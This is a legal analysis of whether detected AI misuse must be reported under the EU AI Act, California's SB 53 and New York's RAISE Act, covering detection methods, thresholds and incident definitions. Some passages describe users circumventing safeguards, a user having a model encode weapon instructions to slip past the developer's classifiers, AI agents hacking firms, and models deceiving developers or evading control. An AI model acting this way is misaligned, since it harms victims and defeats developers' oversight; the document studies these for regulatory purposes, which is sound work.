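# Does detected AI misuse count as a reportable serious incident? The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act applied to real cases

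## Which companies must report, and what misuse they detect

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that run large AI models monitor how people use those models. They regularly catch people trying to break into computer networks, commit fraud, build weapons or plan attacks. *Misuse* means a person's use of an AI model for a harmful or prohibited purpose, whether or not the person succeeds. The company typically closes the account and adjusts its safeguards, and in a few notable cases it also publishes a description on its website. The question in each case is whether the law also required the company to tell a government.

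The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, each require developers of the most capable models to report certain events to a public authority. Such an event is a *serious incident* under the AI Act and a *critical safety incident* under both state laws. Both terms depend mostly on harm that has already happened, so a company can detect something alarming and stop it without having to report it. Whether it must report depends first on which companies and models the laws cover, and then on the facts of each case.

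### How companies find misuse, and what they do about it

Most detection starts with software. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a prohibited kind of content, scan what users type and what the model answers. They can block an exchange immediately or flag it for human review. To find images of child sexual abuse, companies also compare a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known images. Users report misuse too. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with reports from the public.

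Human investigators matter most where no single message looks bad. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes how investigators traced a suspected Russian espionage operation that used Claude, the company's model, to register web domains, configure servers and send phishing emails. Asking for help registering a domain is ordinary, and the purpose becomes clear only from the surrounding activity. AI companies can also learn of misuse from police. They receive official requests for account records, including emergency requests, and such a request may be the first sign that a user has done something outside the chat.

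Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its Transparency Hub, about eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the previous six months. Between January and June, it also received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These totals do not show how many of the banned users were dangerous, because Anthropic bans accounts for any breach of its terms, including use from a country it does not serve, and does not break the total down by reason.

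Unlike the three AI laws, US federal law requires online services to report one kind of misuse on detection alone. They must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know of it, without first establishing how many people it hurt. Anthropic sent the center 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026.

Outside that area, the company mostly decides what happens after detection. The mildest response is to refuse the request, and the conversation may then continue. Stronger responses are warnings, suspensions and permanent bans. The company may also warn victims of an intrusion and share what it knows with the police or other firms. Anthropic writes in its September report that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves Anthropic to decide what was appropriate. A ban does not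 always reach the offender. In one case in the same report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks, so the customer on record was itself a victim.

The last of the usual responses is a public threat report, and most of what outsiders know comes from these reports. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). OpenAI has published such reports since early 2024. One of them, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that OpenAI banned. The reports cover only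 selected cases, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it has found, and as not typical of misuse in general.

They also show that one developer may see only a small part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misuse its models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. A developer therefore often sees the preparation but never learns the result, which is a problem for reporting duties that depend on the result.

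### Whom the three laws cover

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Only providers of models in the top tier, *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, must report serious incidents. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the current threshold for this tier at more than 10^25 computing operations in training. It names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above the threshold, though their makers have since superseded all four. The duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities.

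The Commission could not enforce the duty in its first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose fines. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explains that models already on the market before August 2025 have an extra year. The first serious test of these powers may come soon. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office has been looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other firms, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers that conduct. Formal investigations could open in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

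The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It requires every *frontier developer* to report incidents. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Many of the law's other duties apply only to large developers, as does the civil penalty for failing to report an incident. Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal. Members of the public can also use the portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a victim or an outside researcher could report an incident that the developer had missed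 or kept quiet about.

New York's law was originally broader. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "safety incident", which, according to Willkie (2025), another law firm, included events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm followed. Some detected misuse could plausibly have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with text almost identical to California's, and legislators won back a few stricter provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The agreed rewrite was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE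 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the original article. It takes its thresholds from California (10^26 operations, and $500 million for a large developer) and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), which has already opened registration for large developers. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Since the act is not yet in force, applying it to misuse that companies reported in 2025 or 2026 is hypothetical, but it is useful because the same kinds of case will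 recur.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train has reporting duties under the EU AI Act but not under California's or New York's law. Both state laws also require the incident to concern one of the developer's *frontier* models, though California encourages reports about smaller ones. This could affect the cases in Anthropic's September report. The company found that the misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and that, apart from one distillation case, none of it involved the Fable or Mythos classes. Developers seldom publish how much computing a model took to train, so usually only the company can tell whether a particular Haiku model is above the threshold.

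### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents but sets out little of the procedure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. Of its three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), only the safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk, and it contains the reporting procedure.

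The Code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as an adequate way for a provider to demonstrate compliance with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*). It therefore still has all of the Act's own duties, including the duty to report.

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and adds that xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter is optional for providers with no systemic-risk model, and the Commission does not indicate which of the smaller companies accepted it. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. If Meta offers a systemic-risk model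 in the EU, it must report serious incidents to the AI Office, just as OpenAI must. But the Code's detailed timetable does not bind Meta, which would have to show that its own procedure satisfies the Act's much less detailed wording.

### Reporting and reassessment

When a company catches someone misusing a model, whether it must report the event to a government is a separate legal question from whether it must reassess the model's risks. The two questions have different triggers and can have different answers, but people easily confuse them because both seem to depend on whether the case was "serious".

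A blog post about an incident does not replace the legal report. Both state laws require the report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. Both states keep these reports confidential by exempting them from their public-records laws. The agencies' annual accounts will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Someone who reads about a case in a threat report therefore cannot easily check whether the company also filed an incident report, but can use the published facts to work out whether the law required one.

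A company reassesses a model's risks based on what it has learned about the model, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Article 55 of the AI Act lists the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks separately from the duty to report. Under the Code, a signatory writes a *safety framework*, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks, and a *Model Report* for each model, which justifies to the AI Office why that model's risks are acceptable. CSET notes that providers should use what they learn from monitoring a model after release to update this analysis. California and New York also require a safety framework, but only from large frontier developers, who must publish it, follow it, review it every year and describe in it what would prompt an update. Whether a case of misuse requires a reassessment in those states therefore depends a good deal on what the company wrote in its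 framework. A smaller frontier developer may have to report incidents even though it doesn't have to keep a framework.

Suppose a user bypasses a model's safeguards and gets an hour of detailed help with a toxin before the company notices and bans the account. If nobody is hurt, the company probably has nothing to report. But if it justified releasing the model on the grounds that those safeguards would hold, it now has evidence that they can fail, which bears directly on whether it must reassess. A scammer who uses the model to polish a few phishing emails may not trigger a duty to report or to reassess, since almost any model can do that and the company has learned nothing new about its own.

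## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider has to report misuse only when it has led to one of four kinds of harm. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by these harms, and Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report such incidents. Neither article mentions misuse. The definition fits a faulty product, such as a diagnostic tool that misreads scans, much better than it fits a chatbot that works normally for a criminal, and this causes much of the legal uncertainty about misuse.

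### The definition and the duty

In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "leads to" a listed harm, whether directly or indirectly. The listed harms are:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
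- an infringement of EU-law obligations that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or to the environment

One of the four is enough. The article sets no minimum number of victims, so a single death qualifies.

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider must track and document serious incidents and report "relevant information" about them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also inform national authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces the text in *Article 55*, part of its annotated online copy of the Act. Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, but the Code of Practice sets limits of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

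The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either provision. The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on EUR-Lex, rewrites one definition in Article 3 ("safety component"), adds two for smaller companies, and leaves Article 55 unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which marks each amendment, shows no change to point 49. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

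Many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry, according to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm. The Commission has clarified them only in part. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the interpretation on which it will base enforcement, while acknowledging that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They have no section on serious incidents. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains the definition phrase by phrase, but it concerns a separate reporting duty for *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. It expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models and refers readers to the guidelines for those models.

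The guidance also still appears to be a draft. The European Commission published it to help providers prepare for the rules, and consultation closed on 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The guidance has become less urgent since the July amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. It is still the best evidence of how the Commission reads Article 3(49), the definition that both reporting duties use, but it applies to general-purpose models only by analogy.

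### Whether deliberate misuse counts

The argument for excluding misuse starts from the words "of an AI system" in Article 3(49). A *model* is the trained network, and a *system* is the product built around it, as OpenAI built ChatGPT around its GPT models. The article covers only the system. If a chatbot answers a fraudster's question as competently as it would answer anyone else's, it is hard to identify any incident or malfunction "of" the system.

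The draft guidance gives this reading some support. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and its examples are misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. None involves a person misusing a working system. The OECD's parallel definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, whereas Article 3(49) has no equivalent of "use".

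However, the Act's preamble does. *Recital 115*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, places the duty on the provider where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital is not binding by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles they explain, and this one addresses both difficulties because it refers to the model and to its use. A similar recital on high-risk systems, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, concerns serious incidents "resulting from the use of their AI systems". So even for systems, the Act's drafters seem to have had more than breakdowns in mind.

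The Code of Practice also suggests that misuse can count. Its glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the use of a model as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", and nothing restricts "other actors" to customers who obey the terms of service. This definition doesn't settle the question, because the Code's reporting deadlines depend on a model's "involvement" rather than its use, but "involvement" is if anything the broader word. The Code's reporting requirements are better evidence. A signatory must analyse the root cause of the incident, including the inputs given to the model and any "circumventions" of its safeguards. People usually circumvent safeguards on purpose, so the drafters must have expected some reports to be about misuse.

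Many cases of misuse also involve an ordinary malfunction. Under the draft guidance, a function malfunctions when it does not perform as intended. If a company has trained a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes and a user gets one anyway, the refusal has malfunctioned. This argument does not work for a request that looks innocent, such as help with registering a web domain, because the model did what its developer wanted. In such cases, the provider's duty depends on whether "incident" covers events in which the product worked as intended. It probably does, since the word would otherwise add very little to "malfunctioning", although the draft guidance plays down the difference between the two.

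The draft guidance also limits causation to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or in a way that amounts to *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, and it excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use". Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A provider would struggle to argue that ordinary criminal use is unforeseeable when its own terms prohibit it and its own investigators look for it. Signatories to the Code would find this even harder, because the Code requires them to consider offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk. Even when someone gets past a safeguard in a way the provider did not expect, the purpose of the misuse will rarely be new.

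The better reading is that deliberate misuse counts as a serious incident when it leads to a listed harm. Under the opposite reading, providers would not have to report some of the events that the rules on systemic risk exist to prevent, such as an attack with a weapon that a model helped to build. Reporting would also depend arbitrarily on whether a killer had to trick the model or only had to ask.

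The same reasoning covers misuse through another company's product. Suppose a start-up builds a chemistry assistant on a large developer's model and a customer uses it to poison someone. The system belongs to the start-up, but the "use of the model" in recital 115 includes use through the start-up's product. The developer may know nothing about the customer, so the Code requires signatories to make it easier for downstream companies, users and others to report what they know to the signatory or the authorities.

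### What each of the four harms requires

Serious harm to health is the easiest criterion to apply. Under the draft guidance, it includes life-threatening injury, even temporary impairment of a bodily function, any condition that requires a hospital stay, and psychological disease serious enough to keep someone from significant life activities. The Code also refers to mental and physical health. Severe depression in a victim of AI-assisted blackmail could therefore qualify. So could harm to the user, because the Act refers to "a person" without excluding users. For example, a user who is hospitalised after following a model's instructions for making a toxin has suffered serious harm to health, even if the intended victim was never exposed to it.

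A disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible to count, which excludes many disruptions. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from another EU law, and it covers any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service. The draft guidance treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contaminates water or soil, disables a power substation that would take years to replace, or destroys patient records that cannot be reliably restored. If a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers for a week and the hospital then recovers everything from backups, the gang has not caused this kind of harm. If a patient dies because of the shutdown, the event falls under the first kind of harm instead.

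The third kind of harm, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, is the only one defined without the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover any such breach, including one email sent in violation of privacy law. The Commission rejects that reading in its draft, partly because authorities would receive too many reports that need no action. It considers infringements reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Its examples are about discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission's limit is sensible but has little basis in the wording of Article 3(49), and a court might not accept all of it.

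The July amendments added to the obligations that this part of the definition might cover. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break this ban by supplying a system that readily produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards. A user can break it only as a *deployer*, which excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity". A business that creates such images with a chatbot would therefore break the ban, but a teenager who does so at home would not, though he may well break other laws. So whether the provider has to report could depend on who misused the model and on whether its safeguards were adequate.

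Serious harm to property is the hardest category to apply to fraud, one of the most common kinds of misuse. The draft guidance was clearly written for physical things. Under it, damage is judged by whether it prevents the owner from using the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Ransomware that permanently destroys a company's data fits reasonably well. Money that a victim willingly transfers to a romance scammer does not, since nobody has damaged anything. But the effect of a "property loss" on people's livelihoods also counts under the draft, and by that standard the theft of someone's life savings is serious. A provider that learns of losses on that scale cannot safely assume that they fall outside the definition, though the loss of a few hundred euros to a fake online shop probably does.

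Environmental harm will seldom be relevant to the misuse that companies have described so far. The draft guidance's criteria for such harm come from other EU laws and cover how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is. An attack on a chemical plant could meet these criteria.

### How close the causal link must be

The harm may follow "directly or indirectly". The Commission's draft applies a but-for test, under which an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. This test can be met even when a human decision comes between the AI's output and the injury. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed.

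Misuse differs from this example because a poisoner who asks a model for a lethal dose knows what he is doing, while the doctor was misled. Many legal systems treat another person's free and deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, at least when courts decide who must pay damages. The draft does not discuss this. But there is good reason not to apply this stricter rule to reporting, since a reporting duty is meant to warn the authorities, not to assign blame, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

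In misuse cases, the but-for test becomes a question about *uplift*, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model. Suppose the poisoner used a substance and dose that the model suggested, and would otherwise have chosen a different method. The test is met even if he would have killed the victim anyway, because the death as it happened depended on the model. If instead he had already bought the poison and looked up the dose, and asked the model only to confirm it, he would probably have done the same thing without the model. The provider then has a fair argument that the model did not cause the death. Much the same argument applies if a ransomware gang uses a model only to correct the grammar of its ransom note, because the victim's files were already encrypted.

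Providers will rarely be able to establish the causal link between a model and a harm with confidence, since they may see only one stage of an operation. The Code therefore requires a signatory to report when it has established the link or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The signatory reports to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know. This lower standard of proof applies only to the causal link, so a mere suspicion that someone was harmed does not count as a serious incident.

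The Code requires signatories to look for information about serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. If a company bans a user who was asking about explosives, and newspapers later name that person as a bomber, the company should connect the two. Article 55(1)(c) also requires providers that have not signed the Code to "keep track of" serious incidents, but does not specify where they must look.

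### Attempts and near misses

An attempt that causes no listed harm is not a serious incident. Article 3(49) requires an event that "leads to" harm and does not mention likely or foreseeable harm. Other definitions in the same article show that the legislators could cover potential harm when they wanted to. A "widespread infringement" includes an act that "has harmed or is likely to harm" people's collective interests, and "systemic risk" includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects".

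Other EU laws have a lower threshold for reporting. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, the operator of an essential service must report an incident that has caused severe disruption or is capable of causing it. So a power company might have to report an intrusion that its engineers stopped before it caused any disruption, while the company whose model the intruders used would have no serious incident to report under the AI Act. The OECD similarly distinguishes an AI *incident*, which has caused harm, from an AI *hazard*, which could cause harm. The Commission's draft, which aims to follow the OECD's framework where possible, cites this distinction.

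The Code separately defines a *near miss* as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". This definition would be pointless if near misses already counted as serious incidents. The reporting rules mention near misses only as supporting information. A signatory reporting a serious incident must include any related patterns it has detected, such as data on near misses. Any other duties that follow from a near miss depend on the rules for risk assessment.

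A plan that fails in its main aim can still cause a listed harm along the way, so not every failed plan is a near miss. An attacker who tries to disable a water plant and is locked out after an hour may already have copied the medical records of its staff. A would-be bomber may injure a neighbour while testing a detonator. The classification depends on whether the event led to one of the four harms, whatever the person was trying to achieve.

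A near miss can also become a serious incident months later, when a banned user acts on what they learned from the model. Signatories to the Code are therefore expected to document relevant information before any serious incident occurs. The Code's drafters note that this information is often scattered and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm. A company that deletes a banned user's conversations after a few weeks may later be unable to explain what its model contributed.

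### Whether a cyberattack is a serious incident in itself

Measure 9.3 of the Code, which sets the reporting deadlines, gives signatories five days to report when their model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. But Article 3(49) of the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches among the four harms. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition "shall prevail" when the Code uses a term that Article 3 defines.

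On the narrow reading, a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms, and Measure 9.3 only sets the deadline for reporting such breaches. The category would still have a purpose, because a signatory normally has fifteen days to report serious harm to property but would have five if the harm came from a cyberattack. The rest of the Code's reporting section fits this reading, since it concerns "serious incidents" throughout and requires a report to describe "the resulting harm" and the victims.

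On the broad reading, the breach is reportable whether or not any other harm follows. Measure 9.3 lists it as a separate result alongside death and the other harms. The inclusion of stolen weights supports this reading. Someone who copies a model's weights injures nobody, leaves the original working and may take no personal data, so on the narrow reading the developer would often have nothing to report. That would be odd, because the theft can put a dangerous model permanently beyond its developer's control, and recital 115 names model theft as something providers must guard against. The Code also requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, seems to adopt the broad reading, since it lists the five-day limit for breaches without suggesting that a further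 harm is necessary.

The narrow reading is the stronger interpretation of the Act, because a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to a regulation, and the glossary rules this out. A company that has not signed the Code therefore has no duty to report a breach as such. Signatories, however, have chosen the Code as their way of demonstrating compliance, so if one ignores the plain wording of Measure 9.3, the AI Office may ask how else it complies. Even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's stated objectives as reproduced in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*.

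The Commission did not resolve the conflict when it published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025. The template's fields follow the information that the Code already requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A cautious signatory will probably report serious breaches anyway, since a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. Even on the broad reading, an incident must involve an actual, serious breach. The Code does not define a serious breach, but a phishing campaign that nobody fell for would not be one.

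A cyberattack can also qualify under the Act's own definition, through data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the fundamental right to the protection of personal data. An intruder who copies a hospital's patient files has no lawful basis for it, and the hospital may have broken its own duty to keep the files secure. Either could be an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". If a model helped the intruder get in, the model's provider would have a serious incident to report, and the dispute over Measure 9.3 would affect only the deadline.

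This route works best for a large theft of sensitive data from an organisation in the EU. Even then, someone has to identify the infringement. A successful intrusion does not prove that the victim's security was inadequate, and it is debatable whether the GDPR applies to a thief who operates from outside the EU. The main constraint is the large-scale requirement in the draft guidance. Almost any intrusion into a company's network exposes some personal data, if only employees' names and email addresses. If that were enough, nearly every successful cyberattack would be a serious incident, even though the legislators left cyberattacks off the list. Under the large-scale requirement, the theft of a million patient files would probably count, but the theft of source code and a staff directory would not. The draft acknowledges that AI Act reports may overlap with GDPR breach notifications, but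 leaves the details for later.

### Whether the harm must occur in the EU

Neither Article 3(49) nor Article 55(1)(c) limits the reporting duty to harm that occurs in the EU. The duty also applies wherever the provider is established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms for the amended text. If a user in Canada kills someone with the help of a model that is also sold in France, the model's provider must, on a literal reading, report it to the AI Office.

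The duty could be read more narrowly, as covering only incidents in the EU. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", and the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires providers to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, which makes sense only for incidents in the EU. The legislators may have assumed the same limit for general-purpose models without writing it down.

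But the difference between the two articles can equally support the wider duty. Reports about general-purpose models go to a single EU body, so nobody needs to know where the harm occurred to decide who receives them. The purpose of the duty also favours including foreign cases. A safeguard that failed in Toronto can also fail in Paris, because the model is usually the same in both places. The fundamental-rights category does have a territorial limit, because conduct can infringe EU law only if EU law applies to it. But a provider that did not report a death, injury or damage to property because the victim was outside the EU would be relying on a restriction that the Act does not contain.

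## What counts as a critical safety incident in California and New York

California and New York require developers to report far less misuse than the EU does. A single death can make misuse reportable under the AI Act. Under the state laws, misuse of an ordinary chatbot is likely to count only if someone used the model to make a weapon of mass destruction, or if the model carried out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised. In both cases, someone must also have been harmed. The two states define a *critical safety incident* in the same words, so a case that qualifies in one will normally qualify in the other.

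### The four kinds of incident

California's definition is in section 22757.11 of its Business and Professions Code, and New York's is in section 1420 of its General Business Law. In the text that the California Legislature passed, four kinds of event qualify:

- death or bodily injury as a result of unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, unauthorised changes to them or their theft
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
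- death or bodily injury that occurs because someone has lost control of a frontier model
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" (deception in a test that was meant to elicit it does not count)

The first three require harm. The fourth doesn't, but it covers the model's behaviour towards its developer rather than misuse by a user. Misuse that harms nobody therefore normally fits none of the four, however dangerous it was. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, reaches much the same conclusion and treats deception as the only exception.

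Shortly before they passed the bill, California's lawmakers limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September bill analysis, lists this among the changes they made to address opponents' concerns.

The weights category can cover misuse of a stolen model. If someone steals a model's weights, removes its safeguards and uses it to injure one person, even slightly, the developer has an incident to report. Bypassing a chatbot's safeguards through its normal interface doesn't count under this category, because the user doesn't access or change the weights. Someone who downloads weights that the developer has published probably has authorised access to them, even if he later breaks the licence.

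Neither state defines "loss of control". The Assembly committee describes it as models operating harmfully without a human overseer's direct control, and it discusses malicious use under a separate heading. A model that helps a poisoner is still doing what a user told it to do, even if the developer whose safeguards failed has in one sense lost control of what the model does. If the user is injured or killed, or injures someone else, the event would have to qualify in some other way.

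The deception category could occasionally apply to misuse that harms nobody. Suppose a user tells a model to encode its answers so that the developer's classifiers won't recognise instructions for a weapon, and the model complies. The definition does not require the model to act on its own initiative, so the developer might have to consider whether the model used a "deceptive technique" against it. But the category more naturally describes models that work against their developers unprompted, and it also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply if the user merely lies about being a toxicologist, because the user, rather than the model, has deceived the developer.

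### The second definition, for whistleblowers

SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident in its protections for employees who report dangers. This definition, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, differs in two ways. It refers to *foundation models*, the broader class of general models that includes frontier models, so it has no computing threshold. Its category for model weights includes damage to or loss of property as well as death and injury. A theft of weights that causes only a financial loss is therefore a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the company has no duty to report it.

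Only the definition in the Business and Professions Code matters for the reporting duty, but the two versions of the definition are easy to confuse. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the reporting duty but uses the term "foundation model". Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* includes loss of property in the loss-of-control category, although neither version does.

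The Labor Code definition mainly determines which employees get the strongest protection from retaliation. A "covered employee" is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this could cover anyone who works on information security, because the definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of property. The company may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

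An employee can therefore sometimes report misuse that the company does not have to report. If a user obtains expert help with a pathogen and then disappears, the company probably has no critical safety incident to report, but an employee who investigated the case might be legally protected if they reported it to the Attorney General. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticises this arrangement because it leaves an ill-defined group of employees with the moral burden of reporting imminent harm. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

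### What makes a risk catastrophic

Most misuse could qualify only under the second category, which depends on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, a developer will contribute materially to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

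The casualty threshold is 51 people, and the natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property may be tangible or intangible, which should include data and cryptocurrency, but a fall in share prices does not count. If a cyberattack destroys $200 million of equipment and wipes $3 billion off the victim's market value, only the $200 million counts, which is well below the threshold for property damage.

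The requirement of a single incident may exclude harm that accumulates. For example, the Institute for Law & AI notes that a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times might not qualify. If a model runs thousands of scams that together take more than $1 billion, a prosecutor might describe them as one operation, while the developer might describe them as thousands of incidents. Neither law specifies how to count them.

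The first kind of conduct listed is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It is the only one of the three that clearly covers a model helping a human attacker. Neither law defines expert-level assistance, which Gluck calls a relatively high standard. A general explanation of how nerve agents affect the body would presumably not meet it, but correcting the errors in someone's attempt to make one might.

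Conventional weapons are not on the list. If a model helps someone design a bomb that kills 60 people, this part of the definition does not apply unless the bomb also spreads something like radioactive material. Nor does it cover a mass shooting that the killer planned with a chatbot. These attacks could kill more people than many chemical attacks, but they could qualify only under one of the other two kinds of conduct, which concern models that act without supervision or escape control.

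The second kind is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes obtaining property by deception, so fraud by an autonomous agent can qualify, but not fraud by a person who uses a model to write his emails. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the definition excludes any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, whatever its scale. It is much harder to decide whether human involvement is "meaningful" in real attacks, where people often choose the target and leave most of the work to the model.

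The third kind is a model evading the control of its developer or user. This could overlap with misuse if, for example, a criminal sets an agent to work and it then escapes his control too. But a model that does what a criminal asks has not evaded its user's control. Nor has it plausibly evaded the developer's control merely because the request broke the developer's rules. If it had, almost any misuse would qualify, and the limits on the other two kinds would have little purpose.

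### What the definition excludes

Both laws exclude three sources of risk. One, lawful federal government activity, will seldom matter for the misuse that companies detect. The other two hold a developer responsible only for what its model adds to a user's abilities.

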